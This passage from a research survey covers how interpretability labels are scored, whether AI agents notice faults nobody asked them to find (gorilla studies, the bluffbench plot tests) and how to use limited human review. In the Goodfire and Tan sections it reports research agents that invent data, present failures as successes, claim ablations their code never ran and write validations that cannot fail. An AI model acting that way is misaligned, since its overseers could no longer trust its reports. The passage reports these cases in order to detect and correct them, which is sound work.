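Clarity and responsiveness use the same calculation. If q is the share of pairs in which the text that fits the label has the higher activation, the value is |2q − 1|. At 85% of pairs it is 0.7, and at 50%, which is chance, it is 0. For purity, a model rates how well each text fits the label, and the measure averages the share of fitting texts over many activation thresholds. Faithfulness is

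(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of generated texts that contain the concept with the feature switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any strength of steering. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the feature off and 28% at the best strength, faithfulness is 0.2.

One SAE feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the strongly activating texts did contain the word "belt". Its clarity was low because a model given only the label will mostly write about clothing. Random test texts tend to hide this error, but clarity exposes it by starting from the label, as Huang and colleagues did. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and its purity was low.

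Puri and colleagues also examined the labels that Choi and colleagues' trained explainer had written for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score had therefore favoured features that respond to things their labels leave out.

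No labeling method scored best on every measure. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on promoted words had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29, but a clarity of only 0.38. Labels that the team wrote from top examples scored 0.57 for clarity and 0.21 for faithfulness. If a pipeline reported only one of these measures, the choice of measure would determine which kind of label ranked higher.

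The four measures have weaknesses too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that texts written from a label cover only part of what the label means, which favours labels that are too narrow. Such a label can get high clarity, and only purity would reveal the problem. The faithfulness test does not check that the steered text is grammatical or makes sense, so nonsense containing the right word can raise the score. It also misses features that suppress a concept. All four measures still depend on a language model's ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of texts where the concept was absent, but on only 45% of those where it was partly present. Responsiveness and purity leave out texts rated as partial matches, which the team considers ambiguous.

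FADE also scores each feature by itself, so the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" could all score well. McCann proposes, but has not yet run, a test that compares similar features. The scorer reads one feature's label and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and picks the text that matches the label. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the scorer would do no better than chance. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test would need about 32 times as many calls to the scorer as an ordinary detection score.

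## Whether AI agents notice what they were not asked to look for

Every score in a pipeline measures something that someone chose beforehand, but many of the discoveries described earlier were of things nobody was looking for. Bach and colleagues were comparing how two classifiers recognise objects when they came across a copyright tag. Interpretability agents can already draw plots, read examples and choose their next experiment, so they could in principle make such a discovery on their own.

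To catch a fault it was not asked to look for, an agent has to see the fault, judge that it matters, and interrupt its task to investigate. Suppose an agent is labelling a feature for "until", and two of the feature's top twenty examples are copies of the same pancake recipe. The agent might not notice that the texts match, or it might notice but consider the match harmless. Or it might mention the copy in its notes and go on to the next feature without checking how much of the dataset is duplicated.

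Most of the evidence on whether AI agents notice things unprompted comes from data analysis, where researchers planted faults in plots and counted how often language models reported them. The method comes from experiments that planted something conspicuous and counted how many people reported it.

### Gorillas in videos, scans and data

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else.

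Trained professionals can also miss things they were not asked to look for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. One set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

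People find much more when they know what to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion missed an average of 4.5. A checklist of known faults should help an agent in the same way, but it can't include a fault that nobody has thought of.

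General ability may not help much either. Across 38 articles, standard measures of cognitive ability were poor predictors of who would notice an unexpected object. This finding about people may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that does better on other tests will also notice more.

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students a dataset containing a hidden picture of a gorilla. Its two files, one for men and one for women, listed the body mass index (BMI) and daily step count of 1,786 invented people. Plotting steps against BMI showed the gorilla waving. One group of students was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say whether anything else could be concluded. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data.

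Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26%), according to *Gorillas in the midst of data* (2021), a blog post about the study. Students without hypotheses were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.034), though 33 students are too few for a precise estimate.

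The students and the radiologists failed for different reasons. Testing the three hypotheses did not require a plot, and many students with hypotheses never made one, so they had no chance to see the gorilla. The radiologists had a gorilla in front of them and missed it. An agent can fail in either way, and a rule that it must always plot its data would fix only the first failure.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected that no one explores data without hypotheses, because people need some idea of what is relevant before they can observe anything. They also called the experiment misdirection because its design distracted students from an obvious pattern. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that they had modelled the experiment on the original gorilla video. The objection weakens Yanai and Lercher's general case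 against hypotheses. It matters less for agents, because a person who gives an agent a narrow task creates the same distraction, usually without meaning to.

### Language models and the same data

In February 2025, Gohel gave the students' data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Your AI can't see gorillas*, 2025). He used only the open-ended instructions. Most students given those instructions had found the gorilla.

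GPT-4o plotted steps against BMI and reported no strong correlation. Gohel then uploaded the plot as an image and told the model to look again. It replied that the points had "unintentionally formed an artistic pattern", and offered to redraw them with trend lines, calculate a correlation or check for anomalies.

Claude reported averages and weak correlations, and described both variables as roughly normal. When Gohel told it to look closely at its scatter plot, it noticed that step counts ended abruptly at 0 and 15,000, and BMIs at 15 and 32. After he uploaded an image of GPT-4o's plot, it described curves, horizontal bands and empty gaps, and concluded that the data were probably artificial or heavily processed.

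Neither model mentioned a gorilla, but Claude finally concluded that the data were fabricated, and an analyst who knows that can stop the analysis without knowing what the points depict. However, Claude reached this conclusion only after Gohel had twice directed it to the plot, and an agent working alone would have delivered the correlations.

Gohel suspects the models did not really look at the plots they created unless he told them to. He also sees an advantage in their reliance on numbers, because people readily see faces in clouds and trends in noise. Two conversations are too few to show how common the problem was, and both models date from 2024.

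### Plots that contradict expectations

Posit, which makes software for data scientists, noticed a related problem while building its own agents. In response, Simon Couch and Sara Altman of Posit created a test called bluffbench, which they describe in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025). They secretly altered 11 well-known datasets, then had a language model plot the data and answer a question about what the plot showed.

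One of the datasets, *mtcars*, lists the horsepower and fuel economy of various cars. Couch and Altman replaced each horsepower value h with

max(h) − h

The altered plot showed each car's horsepower as 335, the highest value in the data, minus its real value, so a car with 110 horsepower appeared at 225. In this plot, fuel economy rose with horsepower. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that it fell, as it does in the real data.

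A milder and more realistic test used 13 invented datasets whose names suggest a pattern that isn't there. In one, exam scores have essentially no correlation with hours of study, except that students who studied 20 to 25 hours did far better than everyone else. The three models were right in roughly 50% to 65% of these cases.

In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) gave models ordinary plots with neutral names such as "x" and "y". Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%, so an inability to read plots does not explain their failures.

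They then gave a second copy of the model only the plot, told it to ignore the axis labels, and passed its description to the main model. The descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. In one case, the second copy correctly reported that larger diamonds were cheaper in the altered data, and the main model still answered that they cost more. The main model had the correct observation, so the failure was in judgement, with more weight given to its prior expectations about diamonds.

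Asking a model to write down only what was visible before interpreting the plot raised accuracy to 92% on the milder cases. No such fix helped with the altered familiar datasets, but newer models did much better on them. The table lists each model that set a new record, with figures from Couch and Altman (2026), *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*.

| Model | Released | Correct on altered familiar datasets |
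| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The original test ran each of the 11 datasets three times. If later runs did the same, each score is based on 33 answers, and the top two models differ by only two answers, which could be chance. The rise from 9% to 73% is far too large for chance to explain. Fable 5's score may be too low, because most of its failures came on questions that triggered a biology safeguard and went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

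Couch and Altman give two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. Their articles may now be in the training data of newer models, which might recognise the test. The conversations are also unusually simple, since the model makes one plot and has to interpret it immediately, whereas a working agent may make a plot hundreds of steps into a task. They guess that a human data scientist would score near 100%.

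An interpretability agent is in a similar position when it examines a component that a published paper has already described. The attention map may not show what the agent expects from memory. The bluffbench results suggest that a model from 2025 would often have reported what it remembered, and that a model from mid-2026 would do so much less often.

### Faults that don't contradict anything

By July 2026, Posit found it hard to fool the newest models by contradicting their expectations, even in longer and messier conversations. Posit also tried the reverse, having the model alter a dataset and then secretly changing the plot to look as though the alteration had never happened. Models reliably pointed this out.

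Posit therefore built a harder test, bluffbench2, around faults that occur in real data, such as a sensor stuck on one value, incorrectly joined tables, swapped columns, or some measurements in different units. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, give the example of a plot of BMI against cholesterol. Most of the points form a noisy cloud, but about thirty lie exactly on a straight line because one clinic's missing cholesterol values were filled in with estimates.

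Each test begins with a few ordinary requests, such as loading a file or summarising a column. The user then asks for the plot that contains the fault. A model gets a full point if it mentions the fault in its reply, and half a point if it does so only after the user asks what it sees in the plot. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 16%. No OpenAI model scored above 10%.

A total of 16% could mean that a model volunteered 16% of the faults, or that it volunteered none and reported 32% when asked. A person could learn about many more faults from the second model by asking a simple question.

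Posit attributes most of the misses to poor vision, because models consistently report slightly clearer versions of the same faults. In an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, about fifty points lay on the line, and Claude Opus 4.8 regularly mentioned them. This is good evidence that models will report a fault they see. But a longer run of points is also easier to recognise as a problem, so the comparison doesn't fully separate seeing the points from judging that they matter.

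By changing fifty points to thirty, Posit made the fault subtler than one that models could already detect, so the 16% score doesn't estimate how often they catch faults in everyday data. The score may also already be out of date, because it predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, and the record on the first bluffbench rose from 39% to 73% in about three months.

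Posit writes that models still lag behind human data scientists on this test, but it gives no human score. Human performance needs to be measured, because people are bad at predicting what they and others will notice. Few would have guessed that 20 of 24 radiologists would miss a gorilla. Analysts who had just loaded a file, summarised a column and made a routine plot might also miss many of these faults.

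Models sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and they missed the fault more often when they did. Fable 5 reported about a quarter of the faults in plots without a fitted line and none in plots with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported about a quarter without the line and less than a tenth with it. A fitted line can hide the data, and in the cholesterol example it would probably run close to the suspicious points.

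However, the models chose when to add a line, and they may have done so more often on plots whose faults were already harder to see. Adding lines at random would show how much of the difference the lines cause. If the effect is real, an agent can easily avoid it by looking at the raw points before drawing a line through them.

### How much a plot helps a model

A language model can calculate directly from the numbers, so it may not need a plot. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested this with GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Does visualization help AI understand data?* They generated 1,200 small datasets, each containing clusters, a curve or an outlier, and asked the models to describe any patterns. The models received the numbers alone, the correct plot alone, or the numbers with a correct plot, a wrong plot or a blank image.

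Correct plots helped most when the pattern was hard to find. On datasets with four or five clusters, GPT 4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with the plot as without it, and Claude was at least 1.7 times as accurate. A blank image did not help, so the benefit came from what the plot showed. Without a plot, the models relied more on summary statistics such as the mean and range, as they had at first with the gorilla data.

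This is relevant to the standard labelling pipeline, where the explainer receives tokens and activations as text, without the histogram or a heatmap. The repeating pattern in the modular addition network, for example, is obvious in a heatmap but would be hard to find in a list of 12,769 numbers. Adding pictures to an explainer's input might help it catch some of what it misses, though this study used simple scatter plots and did not test labels.

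Plots can also mislead a model. In one condition, the numbers formed two to five clusters while the plot showed only one. The models were less accurate than with no plot, and they mentioned the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials. They usually answered that there were two clusters, which matched neither the plot nor most of the datasets. An agent with a bug in its plotting code would face this kind of mismatch.

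Posit's reversed trick suggests that newer models are better at catching such a bug, at least when they have just changed the data themselves and know what the plot should look like. A correct plot can also mislead a model. When only a few points lay beyond the peak of a parabola, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the curve logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid in 91% of its answers with the correct plot and 25% with only the numbers.

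### Agents at work on interpretability

All these tests are indirect evidence about interpretability. An analyst knows roughly what cholesterol values to expect, but nobody knows in advance what most features of a new model should look like, so it is harder to tell whether an odd result is an error or a discovery. Interpretability researchers also spend much of their time reading coloured text, which a model may read better than scatter plots. Some faults, such as absorption, are not visible on any one feature's page.

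Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in an interpretability project and counting how many agents and how many people report each one. For example, they could duplicate some of the texts, shift the activations by one token or supply a network with random weights. The accounts published so far describe what went wrong in practice but do not measure how often.

The interpretability company Goodfire had been using agents for several months when it published *You and Your Research Agent* in 2025. *You and Your Research Agent* describes a bias towards optimism in these agents. They take shortcuts, for example by inventing data when a bug stops them from getting the real results. They also present failures as successes. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", although always answering yes would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of positive and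 negative cases.

Goodfire calls the last form "eureka"-ing, which means mistaking a bug for a breakthrough. An agent makes a mistake that produces 100% accuracy, then reports the result at face value. An experienced researcher would be suspicious of such a good result and look for an error, perhaps a test set that overlaps with the training data. The agent sees the number but does not recognize it as a warning, so it has no reason to stop.

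Goodfire's agent, Scribe, also succeeded in an open-ended search. Goodfire gave it a genomics model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it for interesting features related to known biological concepts. Scribe found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2.

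Goodfire had not told the agent which feature to find, so this result is closer to unprompted discovery than anything in the plot tests. But the agent's whole task was to find interesting features, so it did not have to interrupt other work. Its broad knowledge probably helped. Goodfire points out that a machine-learning specialist might not recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the three DNA sequences that signal the end of a gene's protein-coding stretch, while a language model would recognise them immediately.

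Goodfire's main practical advice is to let agents work in a notebook, a document that keeps code, results, figures and comments together. The agent can run a few lines, look at the output and correct a mistake without restarting everything. A person can later follow the experiment from top to bottom, which makes errors easier to find. But someone still has to read the notebook, and Goodfire says human checking is now the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

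Goodfire uses critic agents to reduce that burden. One kind reviews an experiment after it ends and lists errors and weaknesses. Another monitors work in progress and intervenes when the agent tries to take a shortcut. A researcher can also discuss an ongoing session with a separate model, and in one such case GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire gives examples of these critics but doesn't report how many errors they catch or how many false alarms they raise.

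A critic has one advantage over the agent it reviews, because its task is to look for faults. The MRI study suggests that this should help a good deal with familiar kinds of error. A critic can still miss a fault outside its instructions, just as the radiologists did while searching carefully for nodules.

Some faults are in the code and would not show up in any figure. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have run ablations, which remove a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Others said they had tested for causation but had used a check that could not show it.

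In one of Tan's examples, an agent was studying a circuit for a task like indirect object identification. Its "validation" checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given, without ever running the model. Every component on the list would pass, whether or not it did anything, and a reader of the final report would see only that validation had succeeded.

Tan and his colleagues are building an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, to catch these problems. It uses an agent's plan, code and findings to check whether the code carries out the plan, whether another agent can rerun or rebuild the experiment and get the same result, and whether the findings also hold in new situations, such as a different model or dataset.

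The first two checks suit automation because a program can compare a claimed ablation with the code line by line, which a person would find tedious. Generalisation is harder to automate because human reviewers disagree about how far a finding should extend. Tan also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator. Planting errors would be a start, since it would show how many known faults the evaluator finds, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

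### Choosing experiments and recognising findings

Goodfire found its agents better at deciding what to try next. After a successful first experiment, they could propose surprisingly good follow-ups, which the company could usually run in parallel. Choosing follow-up experiments is a large part of pursuing an anomaly once an agent has recognised one.

The company nevertheless believes that many promising leads go unexplored because agents lack the guidance or intuition to consider them. It has difficulty telling agents how to balance exploration against focus. Investigating every strange plot may use computing power on things irrelevant to the task, but an agent that never does so will miss whatever its instructions leave out.

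Epoch AI, a research group, reported less favourable results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings.

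A model can also choose the right experiments but give the most important result no more space in its report than the others. In interpretability, it could run the right test on a feature, record that the feature was inactive on "short", and list this as a minor exception to the explanation "starts with S". Readers would then have to recognise the result's importance themselves.

A second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. Hults and colleagues suggest addressing medical errors caused by inattentional blindness with a further review by people who have different expectations or goals. Goodfire's use of GPT-5 to check Claude's code is similar, though two language models trained on much the same text may miss more of the same things than two people with different jobs would.

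## How to place limited human attention

People and language models miss different things, so people are useful second reviewers, but Goodfire already finds that human checking is the main limit on its agents' work. A team with a day or two of reading time has to choose which features a person opens and what evidence each feature's page shows. These choices largely determine which faults the person can find.

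### Random samples and planted faults

The simplest design is to pick features at random and have someone read each one's full page. If a share f of all features has some fault, the chance that a sample of n features includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of an SAE's features share a fault, a random sample of 100 features has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Because the sample is random, the reader can also use it to estimate how common the fault is in the whole SAE. But if only one feature in 10,000 has the fault, a 95% chance of finding it requires inspecting about 30,000 features, which takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

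A reader can look at a faulty feature without recognising the fault, just as the radiologists looked straight at a gorilla without noticing it. If a share f of features are faulty and a reader recognises each fault with probability c, the chance of catching at least one case in n features is 1 − (1 − cf)ⁿ. With f at 1% and c at 50%, reading 100 features gives a 39% chance and reading 300 gives 78%. Reaching 95% takes about 600.

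One way to measure the catch rate, c, is to plant faults. Someone other than the reader damages a few sound features and mixes them into the reading queue. They might swap in the label of a similar feature or move the colouring one token to the right. A reader who reports 10 of 20 planted faults has a catch rate of about 50%, though with only 20 the true rate could be from 27% to 73%. If the same reader finds four real faults in 400 random features, the best estimate is that the sample contains eight, or 2%.

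A catch rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. Someone who notices every swapped label might still miss a duplicated pancake recipe. Readers who know about the planted faults may also look harder than usual, which can make the measured rate too high. And people can plant only the faults they have thought of. The gorilla experiments suggest a partial remedy, which is to plant some oddities unrelated to the reader's task.

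### A blinded rubric

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement of whether a feature is interpretable. To compare their SAE features with neurons, team member Adam Jermyn scored both blind. His rubric gave points for how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well the activations and the promoted words fitted it.

The team had relied mainly on top examples in earlier work. It came to see this as a mistake because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one at their highest activations. This time it divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn formed one hypothesis about the unit and scored each interval against it. A reader using this method on the invented "until" feature would have seen the furniture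 manual as well as the recipes.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form a hypothesis. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fit the hypotheses better.

Blinding made it harder for Jermyn to favour his team's own SAE, but he may still have recognised some neurons by their jumbled examples. Because he was the only annotator, we can't tell how far another person would have agreed. The result also doesn't cover 460 of the 4,096 features, which the team excluded beforehand because they were never or almost never active. The rubric can't detect absorption, because it doesn't show in a feature's own examples.

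Some studies show people only the units that a pipeline already rates highly. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts checked labels for 30 features of a model that searches medical texts. The team chose the features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The experts read a label and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active. Their pooled answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. This is good evidence that the best-scoring labels are usable, but the study didn't test lower-scoring labels, so it can't show how well they would do or whether the scorer had rejected good ones.

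### Choosing what a classifier should ignore

A person can use limited time better if a program first finds the few features that matter for a particular decision. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by using gender, and the training labels could not show whether it had.

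The team then tested the classifier on balanced data that included female professors and male nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. Its accuracy in the group where it did worst was 24.4%.

Their method, SHIFT, has three steps.

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with the largest effects.
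2. A person inspects those features and judges which are irrelevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.

After this edit, the classifier's predictions matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0%, close to chance. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 76.0%. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised profession accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also had a program pick features using gender labels, which the person did not need. The program's choices gave the same 88.5% accuracy overall but only 62.9% in the worst group.

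The team had in effect planted gender as a fault, so they could measure how much of it the person removed. This also means the experiment shows that someone can recognise a familiar shortcut in a short list of features, but not how often they would recognise an unfamiliar one, such as the padding around aeroplane photographs. SHIFT also can't expose a shortcut that the SAEs missed, and in this study the SAEs left out between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations.

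### Replacing the person in SHIFT

Two members of that team later helped to automate the method as a test for comparing SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, ranked each feature by

(d · P) × (a₁ − a₀)

where d is the feature's direction, P is the classifier's list of weights, and a₁ and a₀ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the concept. Suppose d · P is 0.5 and the feature averages 3 on nurses and 1 on professors. Its score is then 1. A feature that is equally active on both gets 0, however closely its direction matches the classifier's.

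Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the person as rater. It read each feature's five top examples and five promoted words, then rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The model tended to miss real connections, rating related features 0. After the researchers adjusted its instructions, its agreement with their own ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They considered this acceptable.

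An SAE's final score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

(accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training data − accuracy before)

For the original experiment with a human judge, this ratio is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Across SAEs, scores with and without the model's judgements correlated at 0.81, so including those judgements changed the comparison only moderately.

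*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, drops the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. A program trains a classifier to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to its prediction. This is fast and suits ranking SAEs, but someone must name the unwanted signal and label examples of it in advance. The automated version has no equivalent of the step in SHIFT where a person could object to any feature on the list, including one nobody had thought of.

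*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a version in which OpenAI's o1 made the open-ended judgement. The model read machine-written labels for a classifier's features and gave lower ranks to those that looked like accidents of the training data. On two datasets, cutting the classifier from eight features to the one o1 ranked highest improved its performance on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that accidental correlations were not the main reason these classifiers failed. A judge that reads only labels also can't reject a feature if the label omits the problem.

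### Paying a crowd to look at the right images

Researchers can ask many people one narrow question instead of having a few experts read whole pages. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how well labels for units in vision networks describe the full range of activations. Their measure was the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept over 50,000 photographs. A computer can record the activations, but people have to say whether each photograph contains, for example, a mountain goat. Collecting those answers would cost about $600 per label.

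A small random sample would be cheap but inefficient. If goats appear in one photograph out of 1,000, a sample of 180 will usually contain none. The team therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative photographs more often and then corrects for having done so. The most informative photographs are those that contribute most to the correlation, in either direction:

q*(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

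Here q*(x) is the ideal chance of drawing photograph x, ā(x) measures how far the unit's activation is from its average, and c̄(x) does the same for the presence of the concept. Nobody knows c̄(x) before people have answered, so the team estimated it with SigLIP, a cheap model that rates how well a text matches an image. The actual sampling rule was

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where p(x) is the equal chance that each photograph would have in an ordinary random sample. To correct the result, the team multiplied each photograph's contribution by p(x)/q(x). A photograph that the rule draws 20 times as often as chance therefore counts for a twentieth as much. A photograph that SigLIP considers worthless still has a fifth of its ordinary chance and counts five times if drawn. Guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer photographs for the same accuracy.

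The equal-chance part also limits the error when SigLIP is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues report in a supplement that guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% of the true correlation for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was 27% with either method.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 photographs and clicked on those that contained the concept. Each answer cost $0.004, and about 23% of answers were wrong. The usual remedy is a majority vote among several workers, but a vote ignores how rare the concept is. The team used Bayes' rule instead:

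P(present | answers) = P(answers | present) P(present) / P(answers)

Suppose a concept has a 5% chance of being in a photograph, and two of three workers, each correct 77% of the time, say that it is. The chance of those answers is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136 if the concept is present and 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041 if it is absent. Weighting these by 5% and 95% gives only a 15% probability that the concept is present, whereas a majority vote would count it as present. If SigLIP's starting probability had been 50%, the result would be 77%. Pooling answers this way cut the number of answers needed by a further factor of about three.

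Together, the two techniques reduced the cost of comparing 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. The labels came from five methods, and the best came from one that fits the whole range of activations. Two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, which the team attributes partly to their focus on top examples. Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

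This human study relied heavily on SigLIP. The team used it to choose the five methods that people would compare, help select the photographs and set starting probabilities. The winning method also used SigLIP to write its labels. A confident SigLIP estimate can outweigh the workers' answers. If a concept starts at 1% and all three workers say it is there, the final probability is still only 27%. When the team replaced SigLIP's starting probabilities with a constant, the winner remained first, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant.

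The supplement gives a rule for this kind of task. With fewer than about 100 answers per unit, SigLIP alone is more accurate than a human study. Between 100 and 1,000, combining the two works best, and above 1,000, human answers work best without SigLIP's starting probabilities. Better raters would probably change these thresholds. Agreement among the paid workers in the main study was only 0.19 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a set of test photographs.

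This design catches labels that are too broad or too narrow, because the workers also assess photographs that activate the unit weakly or not at all. But like the choice between two images, it does not let people report anything they were not asked about.

### DECODE: an expert and a classifier

Kim and colleagues tried to combine expert reading with coverage of a whole SAE. Their system, DECODE, sorts features into categories that each suggest a different repair, such as retraining the SAE or rewriting the label. They tested it on the 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

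Each feature comes with 20 examples, five from each quarter of its activation range. Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each write a label, and each label gets a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. To measure how far the explainers agree, a program splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts in full if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did.

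Suppose two explainers write "'until' in instructions", and the third writes "'until' in instructions, cooking". The shared group has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and "cooking" doesn't count toward it. Dividing by three gives a consensus of 0.83.

The expert works through three stages. In the first, the expert sees pairs of features with similar directions and decides whether the division between them makes sense. One expert found a feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", while its partner was active on "state". Both labels were accurate, and only comparing the features revealed that "state" was an arbitrary exception. In the second, the expert reads a feature's examples and judges whether the labels fit them. In the third, the expert looks again at the labels that did not fit and decides what went wrong.

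Within each stage, DECODE trains a small classifier on the expert's decisions and uses it to label the remaining features, so the expert doesn't have to read every one. It chooses features for the expert in three phases. It first shows typical features from different clusters, to give the classifier varied examples. It then shows the features the classifier is least certain about, and finally those where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it.

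Three interpretability researchers each used the system for about two hours and made between 138 and 168 decisions. The table shows how many features ended up in each category after the classifier labelled the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The labels fit the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
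| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in the wording or spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, field or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

The main result was consistent across all three sessions. Nearly half of the features look noisy, and better labels would not fix them. The counts for the two kinds of explainer error varied widely. For example, one expert's session produced 70 cases of missed syntax and another's produced 1,187.

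To check the decisions, Kim and colleagues built a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had personally placed in a final category. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers labelled these independently, and the researcher settled the final answers after reading the model's reasons. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. The table compares each source of labels with the reference set by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

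| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, with no person | 0.36 |
| One expert's whole session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Only the features that expert read | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the features the classifier labelled | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Reading helped most with noisy features. The thresholds identified only 10% of them and classified 58% as well explained, whereas the experts identified 67% to 87%, depending on the session. But the experts identified fewer of the well-explained features, 55% to 75% compared with 84% for the thresholds.

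The three experts' score of 0.62 covers only the reference set, so it doesn't show that they produced good labels for the whole SAE. At least one of them had read each feature in that set, so the score includes no classifier labels. Almost all of the improvement came from replacing classifier labels with human ones, which added 158 correct labels, compared with a net nine from majority voting. The other 16,151 features have no human labels, and nobody has measured the accuracy of their categories. It may be higher than 0.23 to 0.29, because the system selected difficult cases for the experts to read.

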